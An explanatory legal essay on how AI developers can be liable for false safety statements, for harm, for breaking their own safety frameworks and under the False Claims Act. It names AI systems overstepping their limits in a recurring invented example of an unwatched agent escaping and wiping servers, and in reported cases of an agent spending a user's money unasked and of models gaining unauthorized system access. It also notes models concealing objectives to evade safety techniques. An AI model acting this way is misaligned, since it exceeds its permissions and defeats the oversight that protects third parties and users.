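# Liability for false statements and liability for harm in AI oversight

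## Two grounds for holding an AI developer liable

Liability is a legal responsibility that a court can enforce, usually by ordering someone to pay. A company that builds advanced AI systems can incur it in two main ways. Statement liability arises from a false or misleading statement, whether or not anyone was physically harmed. Harm liability arises from damage that the company's conduct or product caused, regardless of what the company said beforehand. The distinction is much older than computers, and a car dealer can be liable in either way. A dealer who winds back an odometer is liable for the deception even if the car runs perfectly. If he forgets to set the handbrake and a car rolls into a shop window, he is liable for the damage even if he said nothing about the brakes.

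Both grounds matter to AI oversight because outsiders learn much of what they know about a new model's risks from the company that built it. Liability for false statements gives regulators, investors and customers some reason to believe the company's disclosures. Even if nobody reads those disclosures, the company still has a reason to be careful because it can be held liable for harm.

American law has no single code for either kind of liability. Liability for harm comes mostly from tort law, the body of rules on remedies for wrongful or injurious acts. Tort law is largely state law that judges developed case by case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). Liability for false statements comes mostly from securities law, consumer protection law and, lately, statutes aimed at AI developers, but some of it is tort law too. Defamation is a tort,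 and the private suit for securities fraud resembles the old tort of deceit, according to the *Introductory Comment* on jury instructions for such suits from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Whether a claim arises from a statement or an injury is therefore a better guide to the kind of liability than the branch of law is.

### An unwatched test run

Suppose a laboratory is testing AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps and operate other software. The laboratory states on its website that a person watches every test run. One Saturday night, nobody is watching. An agent escapes its test environment, reaches the internet and wipes several servers at a company that has never done business with the laboratory. This example is invented, but it has a real counterpart in the suit against OpenAI that the California Attorney General announced in November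 in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

A claim for the false statement is based on the sentence on the laboratory's website. A statement is false if what the speaker asserted doesn't match the facts, and here the staff roster establishes that. The falsehood must also be material, meaning important enough to affect the decision of the person it was addressed to, such as an investor's decision about shares or a customer's decision about a product. Many fraud laws also require scienter, a guilty state of mind that is usually knowledge or recklessness. In *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd.* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court described it as an intention "to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". In the laboratory's case, scienter would depend largely on what the person who approved the sentence knew. She may have known that weekend shifts went unstaffed, or she may have copied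 the line from an older page, written when it was true.

Who may bring the claim depends on the statute. The main federal rule against securities fraud is Rule 10b-5. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Securities Fraud*, a private plaintiff who relies on it must prove that there was a false statement or omission about a material fact, that it was made with scienter and in connection with the purchase or sale of a security, that the plaintiff reasonably relied on it, and that it caused the loss. Only people who bought or sold the securities can sue, which excludes the company whose servers were wiped, even though it has the clearest grievance.

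Public authorities have less to prove than private plaintiffs. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, need not show that anyone relied on the falsehood when it asks a court to forbid future violations, as the Ninth Circuit held in *SEC v. Rana Research* (available through Justia). The SEC must still prove scienter under Rule 10b-5. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that it need not do so under two provisions of the Securities Act of 1933, so a defendant can be liable under those provisions for a false statement made without intent to deceive.

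The outside company would start with what happened to its servers, and its most natural claim is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. In California, the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024) requires the plaintiff to prove that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. Whether the laboratory was negligent depends partly on whether it owed any duty of care to a company it had no relationship with.

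The company must show that leaving the desk empty caused its loss. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a defendant's conduct does not count as a substantial factor if the plaintiff would have suffered the same harm anyway. If the agent spent two hours breaking into the servers, a person at the desk could have stopped it, and the laboratory's failure to post someone there caused the damage. If the break-in took four seconds, that person could only have watched it happen, and the company would need to point to some other carelessness, such as a badly sealed test environment. The company must also show that the connection was direct enough, which usually means that the laboratory could reasonably have anticipated this sort of injury. Courts are more willing to compensate for damaged property than for lost revenue alone, as the Congressional Research Service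 notes.

The outside company never read the sentence on the website and does not need it for this claim. Its lawyers would probably still show the sentence to the jury as evidence that the laboratory itself thought a watcher was a sensible precaution.

Strict liability is liability for harm regardless of how much care the developer took. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) recounts an incident from February 2025 in which OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his permission, although OpenAI had built safeguards against that kind of purchase. To win a negligence claim, the reporter would have to show that the safeguards fell short of reasonable care, whereas under strict liability their quality would not matter.

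Strict liability covers only certain situations, however, and the unwatched test run does not fit easily into either of the two likely ones. Products liability applies to commercial sellers of defective products, and the laboratory had not sold its agent to anyone. Even a claim over a system on sale would face an obstacle, since Haykel reports that US jurisdictions have typically classed stand-alone software as a service rather than a product. The other route is the rule on abnormally dangerous activities, of which blasting is the textbook example. The Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* reproduces the version in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law, which requires a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm. The outside company would have to persuade a court that testing a capable agent counts as an abnormally dangerous activity.

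### When only one ground applies

If the desk were empty all weekend but the agent caused no harm, the sentence on the website would still be false. Without an injury, there would be no claim in negligence or strict liability, but the developer could still be liable for the false statement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, and its 1983 policy statement is still a convenient summary of its test. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances, and if it is material (FTC, 1983). The agency does not have to show that anyone was actually deceived or that the business intended to deceive.

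It also presumes that claims are material when they significantly involve health or safety. It is less clear that this presumption would help here. The FTC had in mind the safety of the product or service on offer, and the laboratory could argue that people choosing a chatbot subscription do not much care who monitors an unreleased experiment at night. A private investor would face a different difficulty if the experiment did no damage, because she needs a loss. She might still have one if an employee revealed that nobody was monitoring the experiment and the share price fell.

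In the opposite case, the agent wipes the servers but the laboratory has never said anything about monitoring. The outside company's negligence claim barely changes, but the investor's claim faces a serious obstacle in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored heavy fuel oil with a sulfur content of close to 3%. A United Nations agency adopted a cap of 0.5% for shipping fuel, and Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. When it later disclosed a drop in storage contracts, its shares fell 41%. An investor sued, arguing that securities regulations had required Macquarie to disclose the threat. The justices held unanimously that a pure omission, where the speaker says nothing, cannot support a claim under the part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with statements. A claim under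 that part can rest on a half-truth, which is a statement that is true as far as it goes but leaves out a critical qualification.

The laboratory would be telling a half-truth if it wrote that "trained staff monitor our test runs" and left out that they do so only from Monday to Friday. If it wrote nothing about monitoring, it would be safe from this claim. But a separate provision makes a company liable for leaving required facts out of the registration statement for a public offering of securities, and the SEC can enforce its own disclosure rules. Still, a company that says less gives private plaintiffs fewer statements to challenge under Rule 10b-5(b).

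### Safety frameworks and system cards

AI developers say a great deal about their models, mostly in two types of document. A safety framework sets out how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. A system card, published with a particular model, describes the tests the developer ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's law on frontier AI, made frameworks compulsory for the largest companies. According to its legislative findings, the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily. The law calls them "frontier AI frameworks" and requires them to address catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

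Statements in these documents vary widely in how easily they can be proven false. A claim is falsifiable if a reader can say in advance what evidence would refute it. "A person watched every test run in March" is falsifiable because one unwatched run would refute it, but "We maintain strong human oversight" is not falsifiable until someone defines "strong". The vaguest statements are puffery, which is praise or reassurance so general that courts hold no reasonable person would rely on it. A company may wrongly expect a phrase to count as puffery. The FTC recalls a seller who called a television antenna an "electronic miracle" and argued that the phrase was puffery. The agency rejected that defense because the phrase made his other exaggerated claims more believable.

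Part of the mixture comes from what California requires developers to publish. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must describe in its framework how it "approaches" ten subjects, including risk thresholds, the adequacy of its safeguards and its internal governance. The description can be a number, a procedure or an aspiration. The report that accompanies a new model, which the developer may include in a system card, has to cover more concrete matters that leave records: the release date, the restrictions on use, the results of risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

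Some of a developer's statements seem to be uncheckable because of their subject. A laboratory can count its test runs, but a statement about whether a model could help cause a disaster is a forecast about rare events and can't be confirmed from logs. A developer that published only checkable statements would leave out much of what its readers most want to know.

### Breaking a published plan

Because a framework is partly a plan, a developer can also be liable for failing to follow it. This third ground is easy to mistake for liability for false statements. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its framework and "comply with" it. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists failure to comply separately from making a false statement, and each carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

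A laboratory can break its safety plan without lying to anyone. For example, it might sincerely write in its framework in January that a person will watch every test run, then lose two employees in March and have nobody to watch the weekend runs. If it announces in April that it has followed its framework throughout, it has also made a false statement. A developer can also follow its plan exactly and still mislead the public about how dangerous a model is, or, if the plan is weak, leave other people's servers unprotected. The distinction between breaking a commitment and deceiving people is less clear in other bodies of law. The FTC, for example, counts failure to perform promised services among deceptive practices.

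| Ground | Who can sue | What the plaintiff must prove | When the case can start | What the developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement, investor's suit under Rule 10b-5 | Buyers and sellers of the securities | Material falsehood or half-truth, scienter, reliance, resulting loss | After the investor has lost money | The investor's losses |
| False statement, public enforcement | The SEC, the FTC or a state attorney general, depending on the statute | Material falsehood or half-truth; scienter under some provisions only | Once the developer has made the statement | Civil penalties under some statutes; a court may also order the conduct to stop |
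| Harm, negligence | The injured person or company | Duty, lack of reasonable care, injury, causation | After the injury | Compensation; punitive damages for egregious conduct |
| Harm, strict liability | The injured person or company | Defective product or abnormally dangerous activity, injury, causation | After the injury | Compensation; punitive damages for egregious conduct |
| Breach of the developer's own framework (SB 53) | The California Attorney General | Failure to comply with the framework | Once the developer departs from it | Up to $1 million per violation |

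### What a company would do about the empty desk

Anyone drafting a rule needs to know what each ground would lead a company to do. The laboratory could pay someone to sit at the desk on weekends, delete the sentence from its website, or soften it to "we take monitoring seriously". Any of these would remove the falsehood from then on, so a company that fears only statement liability may well edit the web page, which costs less than a night shift. People raised this worry as soon as they read SB 53 closely. One remark on the LessWrong page for *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* is that the ban on misleading statements gives companies an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all.

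Under harm liability, rewording the website does not help the laboratory, because it does not protect the servers. Only employing a watcher helps, and only to the extent that the watcher would prevent damage. Yet harm liability also gives developers a reason to keep quiet. People injured by an AI system often struggle to prove, or even to notice, that the system was responsible, and information from developers can help them trace the connection, as *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) from the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, acknowledges. A candid system card may therefore help a future plaintiff. A duty to follow its own plan gives the laboratory a reason to staff the night shift while the plan remains unchanged, but the laboratory wrote the plan and can revise it, provided that it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Its choice will depend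 on what the watcher costs, how likely anyone is to discover that nobody is watching, and how much a court could make it pay.

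## Proving that investors were misled

Suppose the laboratory with the empty weekend desk has since sold shares to the public. Its website still carries the sentence "a person watches every test run", although the head of safety has known since January that nobody works weekends. One Saturday in June, an agent escapes and wipes another company's servers. A newspaper reports both the escape and the empty desk, and the shares fall from $50 to $40. An investor who bought in May wants to recover her loss of $10 per share.

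Her lawyers would file a class action, a single suit on behalf of everyone who bought shares while the sentence was on the website. Under Rule 10b-5 they must prove all five of misstatement, materiality, scienter, reliance and loss causation. Judges dismiss roughly half of these suits and most of the rest settle, so very few reach a jury. The main dispute is therefore over the motion to dismiss, in which the company argues that the complaint would fail even if every fact alleged in it were true.

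### The misstatement

Keeping the sentence out of its official filings doesn't protect the laboratory from a securities claim. In *In re Carter-Wallace* (1998), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held that technical advertisements for an epilepsy drug in medical journals could support such a claim, because market professionals might use them to value the company. System cards have a similar specialist readership, so the same reasoning would probably cover them.

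A laboratory is safer from investor suits if it says nothing. Rule 10b-5, as quoted in FindLaw's *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*, covers an omitted fact only if it was "necessary in order to make the statements made" not misleading. Under *Macquarie*, then, the investor who bought in May would have had no grounds to sue if the laboratory had deleted its sentence in January.

The laboratory could also have phrased the sentence as an opinion. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds sued. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong.

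The Court described three ways in which an opinion can still mislead:

- The speaker does not hold it.
- It contains a false fact. An example would be "we believe the model is safe to release because outside evaluators tested it for six weeks", when they had six days.
- The speaker leaves out facts about the basis for the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The Court imagined a company that declares its conduct lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

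A developer that says it believes its model is safe, without having run the usual tests, would be in much the same position as that company. But the Court added that investors do not expect every known fact to support an opinion. One engineer's dissent would probably not make the developer's statement misleading, but an objection from the whole evaluation team might. *Omnicare* concerned a registration statement, but the Second and Ninth Circuits have since applied it to Rule 10b-5.

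The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives forecasts separate protection. In a private suit, a listed company is not liable for a forward-looking statement if it labels the statement as such and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without adequate warnings, the plaintiff must prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. Several appeals courts treat the two protections as alternatives, so in those courts meaningful warnings can protect a company from liability for a forecast that the speaker did not believe.

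The statutory definition includes management's plans for products and operations, so it covers "we will have a person watching every test run from July". It does not cover "a person watches every test run", which describes the present. A prediction about a model's behavior, such as "this model will not help anyone make a weapon", may not fit the definition, since it is neither a plan nor a financial projection.

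A warning can mislead investors if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2018, Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue over that statement.

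### Materiality and puffery

The investor must next show that the falsehood mattered. The Supreme Court set the test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what shareholders should have been told before voting on a sale of their company. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have viewed its disclosure as having "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available".

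Materiality is hard to judge when an event may never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company had publicly denied three times that it was holding merger talks, when it was. Shareholders who sold after the denials missed the higher price the merger brought. The Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on how likely the event is and how large it would be for the company.

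Suppose the laboratory is worth $100 billion, and a serious escape would destroy $30 billion of that by driving customers away. If leaving the desk empty raises the yearly chance of such an escape from 1% to 2%, the expected loss grows by 1% of $30 billion, or $300 million. That is 0.3% of the company's value, or 15 cents on a $50 share. If the chance rises to 11% instead, the expected loss grows by $1.50 a share. An investor might well consider 15 cents unimportant, though courts do not apply the test this literally and have set no threshold.

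The test works awkwardly for catastrophic risks because a shareholder can lose no more than her shares are worth. If an escape did $2 trillion of damage to other people, the magnitude in her calculation would still be at most $100 billion. Rule 10b-5 protects investors, and a danger that is enormous for the public can be only moderately important to them.

Claims based on puffery also fail at this step. The health insurer Cigna stressed integrity in its code of ethics and told investors that it devoted significant resources to complying with the law. Regulators then found serious failures in its Medicare business. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the Second Circuit held that Cigna's statements were too generic for a reasonable investor to rely on.

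A claim like "Safety comes first" is much easier to challenge when the company also publishes a number that an investigator can recompute. Massey Energy, a coal company, published its accident rate alongside statements about its commitment to safety. After an explosion killed 29 miners at one of its mines in 2010, shareholders alleged that the published rate was false. A federal judge in West Virginia let the suit proceed in 2012, and the company that had bought Massey later settled it for $265 million.

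### What the speaker knew

Scienter is often the hardest element to establish at the start of a case. Under the 1995 act, the complaint must contain facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter. The act also generally suspends discovery, the stage at which the parties must hand over documents, until the judge has ruled on the motion to dismiss. So before the investor can demand the staff roster, she needs evidence of what the laboratory knew. In practice, that evidence comes from former employees, journalists or a government investigation.

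In *Tellabs*, the Supreme Court held that a complaint survives if a reasonable person would find the guilty explanation at least as compelling as any innocent one. If the head of safety approved the website text a week after receiving a roster with blank weekends, the investor's complaint should survive. If a communications officer copied the sentence from an older page, carelessness is the better explanation and the suit probably ends.

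Who wrote the sentence matters more here than its wording. Courts disagree about when they may combine one employee's knowledge with another's statement, so a company whose publicists never see the test logs is harder to sue than one whose engineers check every sentence. A regulator would want nearly the opposite. The advantage is limited because appeals courts accept recklessness as a form of scienter, and a publicist who ignored repeated warnings about the roster could be reckless.

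### Reliance and the share price

The investor has probably never visited the laboratory's website, but in *Basic* the Court allowed plaintiffs to presume reliance when shares trade in an efficient market. The price in such a market reflects public information, so anyone who relies on the price relies indirectly on the statement. Without the presumption, each buyer would have to prove what she had read, and a class action would be impractical. A venture fund that invests in a private laboratory cannot use the presumption and must show that it relied directly on the statement.

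The company can rebut the presumption by proving that the statement did not affect the share price. Goldman Sachs did so after more than ten years of litigation. The bank had published bland sentences such as "our clients' interests always come first". In April 2010 the SEC accused it of selling clients an investment without telling them that a hedge fund had helped choose the contents and was betting against it. Goldman's shares fell by about 13% in a day. Shareholders argued that the bank's sentences had kept the price from falling sooner, not that they had raised it.

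In *Goldman Sachs v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021) the Supreme Court told lower courts to consider how generic a statement is when deciding whether it affected the share price. The inference that later bad news corrected a statement is weaker the more general the statement and the more specific the news. The Second Circuit reconsidered the case in 2023 and ruled that the shareholders could not sue as a class. Newspapers had already reported on the bank's conflicts of interest more than thirty times without the share price moving.

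A developer that says "we are committed to safety" has two possible defenses if investors sue over the statement. A judge may dismiss the suit at the outset because the statement is puffery. If the suit survives, the developer can argue later that the statement was too general for news of an unfilled safety post to correct it.

### The loss

Finally, the investor must show that the falsehood caused her $10 loss. Dura Pharmaceuticals had allegedly misled investors about the prospects of an asthma spray device. Its shares fell by almost half when it announced poor drug sales, which were unrelated to the device. When the company later announced that regulators would not approve the device, the shares dipped but almost fully recovered within a week. The Supreme Court held in *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005) that paying an inflated price is not in itself a loss, and that the plaintiff has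 to show that the falsehood caused a later loss.

Economists usually address the question with an event study, which compares a share's price change with the change expected from the rest of the market's movement. If comparable AI shares fell 6% on the day of the newspaper story, the market accounts for $3 of the laboratory's $10 drop. The parties would then argue over the other $7. The laboratory might say that $4 of that reflects customers and regulators reacting to the escape, which would have happened whatever the website said. The investor would answer that the false sentence had concealed exactly that danger. Federal appeals courts differ in how far they accept the investor's argument.

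A company can also keep investors from proving a loss by correcting a false statement quietly. If the laboratory had changed the web page unnoticed on the day it reported excellent earnings, the share price might never have fallen in response.

### One sentence in five wordings

These facts are the same throughout the table: nobody watches weekend runs, the head of safety knows this and approves the text, and the shares fall when the news comes out.

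| Wording | Likely fate under Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|
| "A person watches every test run." | The best claim for an investor. The roster proves it false, and the dispute moves to materiality and the size of the loss. |
| "We take the oversight of our models extremely seriously." | Probably dismissed as puffery. If it survives, the company can argue that it had no effect on the price. |
| "We believe our monitoring of test runs is adequate." | Fails if the belief was sincere and had a reasonable basis. Succeeds if, say, the head of safety had told colleagues the monitoring was inadequate. |
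| "We plan to have a person watching every test run from July, but we may be unable to hire enough staff." | Protected if the warning is meaningful. The protection weakens if the laboratory had already canceled the hiring. |
| "If nobody were watching a test run, an agent could escape." | A half-truth, because the desk is already empty. A plausible claim after *Alphabet*. |

The first wording gives a reader the most information and exposes the laboratory to the most legal risk. The last shows that cautious language doesn't always protect the speaker. The laboratory could also write "nobody watches our test runs at weekends", which is precise and safe under Rule 10b-5 but might displease its customers.

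### Section 11 and Anthropic's prospectus

Congress removed most of these obstacles for the registration statement, which a company must file to offer shares to the public and which includes the prospectus that buyers receive. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood, or omitted a required material fact, when it took effect. They need not prove scienter, and usually need not prove reliance. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court called the company's liability "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". Directors and underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, have a defense if they investigated with reasonable care, but the company does not. The company can reduce the damages by proving that something else caused the price to fall, whereas *Dura* placed the burden of proving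 causation on investors.

The 1995 safe harbor for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings, so a company going public must rely on the older "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which lets judges find a forecast not misleading because specific warnings accompanied it. *Omnicare* still protects the company's sincere opinions.

These rules now apply to Anthropic, a leading AI developer, which filed its registration statement on October 26. The statement took effect on November 18. According to Anthropic (2026), the offering was for 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. A Section 11 claim would depend on the text that took effect in November, including any amendments to the October draft.

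The October draft's risk factors fill more than 90 pages (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*) and run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says its models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. It also says the models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic adds that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

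Most of this protects Anthropic, because an investor who loses money when a model misbehaves will struggle to argue that the company hid the possibility. The word "may" is less safe. If the ability to measure alignment had already declined by November 18, an investor could argue, as in *Alphabet*, that Anthropic had presented an existing problem as a future one. Nothing in the two reports suggests that it had declined, and a decline would be hard to prove because the term is vague.

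Anthropic avoided the same problem on another subject by describing actual incidents. Four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and one had used a password it found to get administrator access and reach a person's private information. According to Mills, Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. That statement is probably easier to test than anything in the warnings. It would be contradicted by an old log, flagged by an Anthropic employee, that showed a model hiding its actions. If nobody had looked at the logs, the statement would be literally true but might still mislead, because readers would assume somebody had.

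The count of four shows how strict Section 11 can be. Suppose a fifth model had broken into a system before November 18 without anyone at Anthropic knowing. A statement that four models had done so would be false, and Anthropic's ignorance would be no defense, although the investor would still have to show that the fifth incident was material. But it would be true to say that Anthropic had identified four. Lawyers who draft prospectuses choose between such phrasings for this reason.

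The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) contain both vague and specific statements. The reference to "our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility" is close to puffery. Anthropic also writes that it intends the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, to be "financially disinterested". That statement would be a serious problem if a trustee had an undisclosed stake in the company.

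Critics have complained more about emphasis than falsehood. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger to sound like a normal business. A lawsuit on that basis would be weak, because tone is hard to prove false and the filing does include the warning. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else. This is largely because Section 11, like Rule 10b-5, judges materiality by what matters to investors.

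For now investors may have little to sue for, although damages could in theory reach the offering's full $93.5 billion. Section 11 damages are the price the buyer paid, capped at the offering price, minus the price at which she sold or, if she still holds the shares, their value when she sues. On November 24 the shares closed at $81.91, below the $83 offering price (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). If every buyer in the offering had sold at that price, they would have lost about $1.2 billion in total. On December 4 the shares closed at $91.88 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic's ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*), so an investor who still held hers and sued that day would have had no Section 11 damages.

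Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought about $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private sale that the registration statement did not cover. They have no Section 11 claim over those shares and would have to sue on another basis, such as Rule 10b-5 or their contracts. Their purchase could also make Section 11 claims harder for public investors to bring. In *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a Section 11 plaintiff must trace her shares to the registration statement. Tracing is easy while only registered shares are trading, but it becomes much harder once insiders and private buyers start selling their shares on the same exchange.

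Anthropic's statements since its listing fall under the ordinary rules, so a forecast that its safeguards will keep pace with its models can have statutory protection in a quarterly report or a press release. The same forecast had no such protection in the prospectus.

### What the SEC has punished

The SEC can act without waiting for a share price to fall, and the 1995 safe harbor does not limit its cases because it applies only to private suits. Since 2024 the SEC has brought a series of cases over exaggerated claims about AI, often called AI washing.

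| Defendant | Claim | What the SEC found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser (March 2024) | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had not built that capability | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, an investment adviser (March 2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
| Rimar Capital and two executives (October 2024) | It had an AI platform for trading shares and other assets | It had no such platform | $310,000 in penalties, plus about $214,000 repaid by the founder |
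| Presto Automation, a listed restaurant technology company (January 2025) | Its drive-through voice system removed the need for human order-takers | Most orders needed human help, and earlier units ran on another company's technology | Order to stop, no penalty |
| Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate (April 2025) | AI completed customers' purchases | Contract workers completed them by hand | SEC lawsuit and parallel criminal charges |

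The SEC did not need to prove intent in the Delphia, Global Predictions or Presto cases, because it relied on provisions that cover negligence. The penalties for Delphia and Global Predictions would be negligible for a large developer, and Presto paid nothing, partly because of its poor finances.

Each of the five cases was about whether a product existed or who did the work, which investigators could check directly. Presto is the closest match for the laboratory. It told the public that no human was needed when one usually was, while the laboratory says a human is there when none is. An SEC lawyer could use much the same evidence in both cases. None of the five cases concerned safety, and a claim that a model "poses low catastrophic risk" would be very different to investigate.

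### Class actions and the case against them

Private suits involve far more money. Investors filed 15 AI-related securities class actions in the first half of 2026, out of a total of 121, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026). InvestmentNews' *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026* (2026) reports that AI suits made up 13% of core filings and nearly three-quarters of alleged investor losses. The loss figure is the fall in a company's market value around the end of the period the suit covers. It doesn't show whether fraud caused the fall, and a few very large companies can account for most of it.

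Press coverage described AI suits as on pace to nearly double in 2026 from the 16 filed in 2025, but that projection deserves some skepticism. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2025 Year in Review* counted 12 AI suits in the first half of 2025 and only four in the second, so doubling the first-half count would have predicted 24 for that year. First-half filings rose from 12 in 2025 to 15 in 2026. CFO Dive (2026) reported that the largest group of the 2026 suits centered on AI development, followed by data centers and hardware. Those categories do not show how many of the suits were about safety.

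Critics have a more basic objection, that almost any corporate wrongdoing can lead to a securities suit. The financial columnist Matt Levine has long joked that everything is securities fraud. A company does something bad, its shares fall, and shareholders sue because it hadn't told them or had claimed to have high standards. Lawyers call this event-driven litigation. An AI accident would fit the pattern well. Investors sued General Motors, for example, over its Cruise robotaxis. The investors' damages would also have little to do with the harm the accident caused. If the laboratory's agent did $10 million of damage by wiping the servers and the laboratory lost $20 billion in market value, the investors' claim could be many times larger than the server owner's.

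The second criticism is that shareholders end up paying themselves, an argument John Coffee of Columbia Law School made in *Reforming the Securities Class Action* (2006). In a simple example, a company has 100 shares, 20 of which were bought while a lie inflated the price by $10. The company pays $200 in damages, which lowers the value of each share by $2. A pension fund holds 10 shares, two of them bought at the inflated price. It recovers $20 and keeps $15 after paying its lawyers a quarter. Its 10 shares lose $20 in value, so the lawsuit leaves the fund $5 worse off.

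The circularity is real for such a fund but weaker for other investors. An investor who owns only the two shares she bought during the lie keeps $15 and loses $4. Insurance also often pays part of the settlement, although the company's shareholders bear the cost of the premiums. The stronger defense of these suits is that they deter lying, but Coffee's criticism still applies there because the executives who approved the statement seldom pay. He proposed making them pay more of the settlement. The SEC made Rimar's two executives pay on a small scale.

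The complaint about event-driven suits is weaker than its supporters sometimes suggest, because an accident alone does not make a case. The investor must still show a false statement, and *Goldman Sachs* has made it harder to rely on a company's general statements of good intentions. Where the statement was specific, as with Massey's accident rate, it is hard to see why investors should have less protection against a lie about safety than against one about sales. An AI developer's share price may depend as much on whether anyone can control its product as on its revenue.

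## False claims for government payment and signed certifications

The federal government buys AI as well as regulating it, and a developer that gives a false assurance to get paid can be liable under the False Claims Act. Congress passed the act in 1863 in response to contractors who had sold worthless goods to the Union during the Civil War. It now applies to anyone who knowingly uses a material falsehood to claim money from the federal government. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for every false claim.

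The laboratory that leaves its desk empty on weekends might sell its agent to a federal agency for $10 million, invoiced at $500,000 a month for twenty months. The contract requires a person to watch every test run before the agency receives a new version, but nobody works weekends during that time. The laboratory can be liable even if its share price never falls and no agent escapes. A "claim" under this act is a request for payment, so the invoices may be false claims, but the sentence on the laboratory's website is not one by itself, even if it misleads people.

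### What makes an invoice false

The easy case is an express certification, a signed statement that the company has met some requirement. For example, a manager might sign the statement "a person watched each test run this month" on every invoice when the staff roster shows that it is false.

Most invoices contain less than that, and the leading case on them is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). Yarushka Rivera was on Medicaid, the public health program for poor and disabled people, and received counseling at a Massachusetts clinic owned by a subsidiary of Universal Health Services. She reacted badly to a drug prescribed by a supposed doctor at the clinic, and later died of a seizure at 17. According to the complaint, the supposed doctor was a nurse, only one of the five people who treated Rivera was properly licensed, and about 23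 employees worked without the licenses they needed. The clinic had billed Medicaid using codes for services such as individual therapy, without disclosing any of these problems.

The justices held unanimously that a bill can be false if it describes a specific service but leaves out that the company broke an important rule about how to provide it, because the description is then a half-truth. Lawyers call this implied certification. An invoice for "supervised testing of version 3" would probably be specific enough, but one that reads "amount due: $500,000" might not be, because the Court declined to decide whether a bare request for payment implies anything about the company's conduct. An agency that wants to be able to sue should use an invoice form that requires the contractor to describe what it did.

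### Whether the agency would have refused to pay

A falsehood is material under the False Claims Act if it has "a natural tendency to influence" payment or could influence it. In *Escobar* the Court called this requirement demanding. It gave the example of a contract for health services that also required American-made staplers. A clinic that used foreign staplers would not commit fraud by billing the government, even if the government had the right to refuse payment. The Court also explained that a contractor who sells guns that do not shoot can't defend himself by pointing out that the contract never mentioned shooting, if he knows that the government always rejects such guns.

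Writing "supervision of test runs is a condition of payment" into the contract would thus help the agency show that the requirement was material, but it would not be decisive. How officials respond when they learn of a violation can matter more. If they found out in April that the weekend desk was empty and still paid the May invoice in full, the Court would treat that payment as "very strong evidence" that the requirement was not material.

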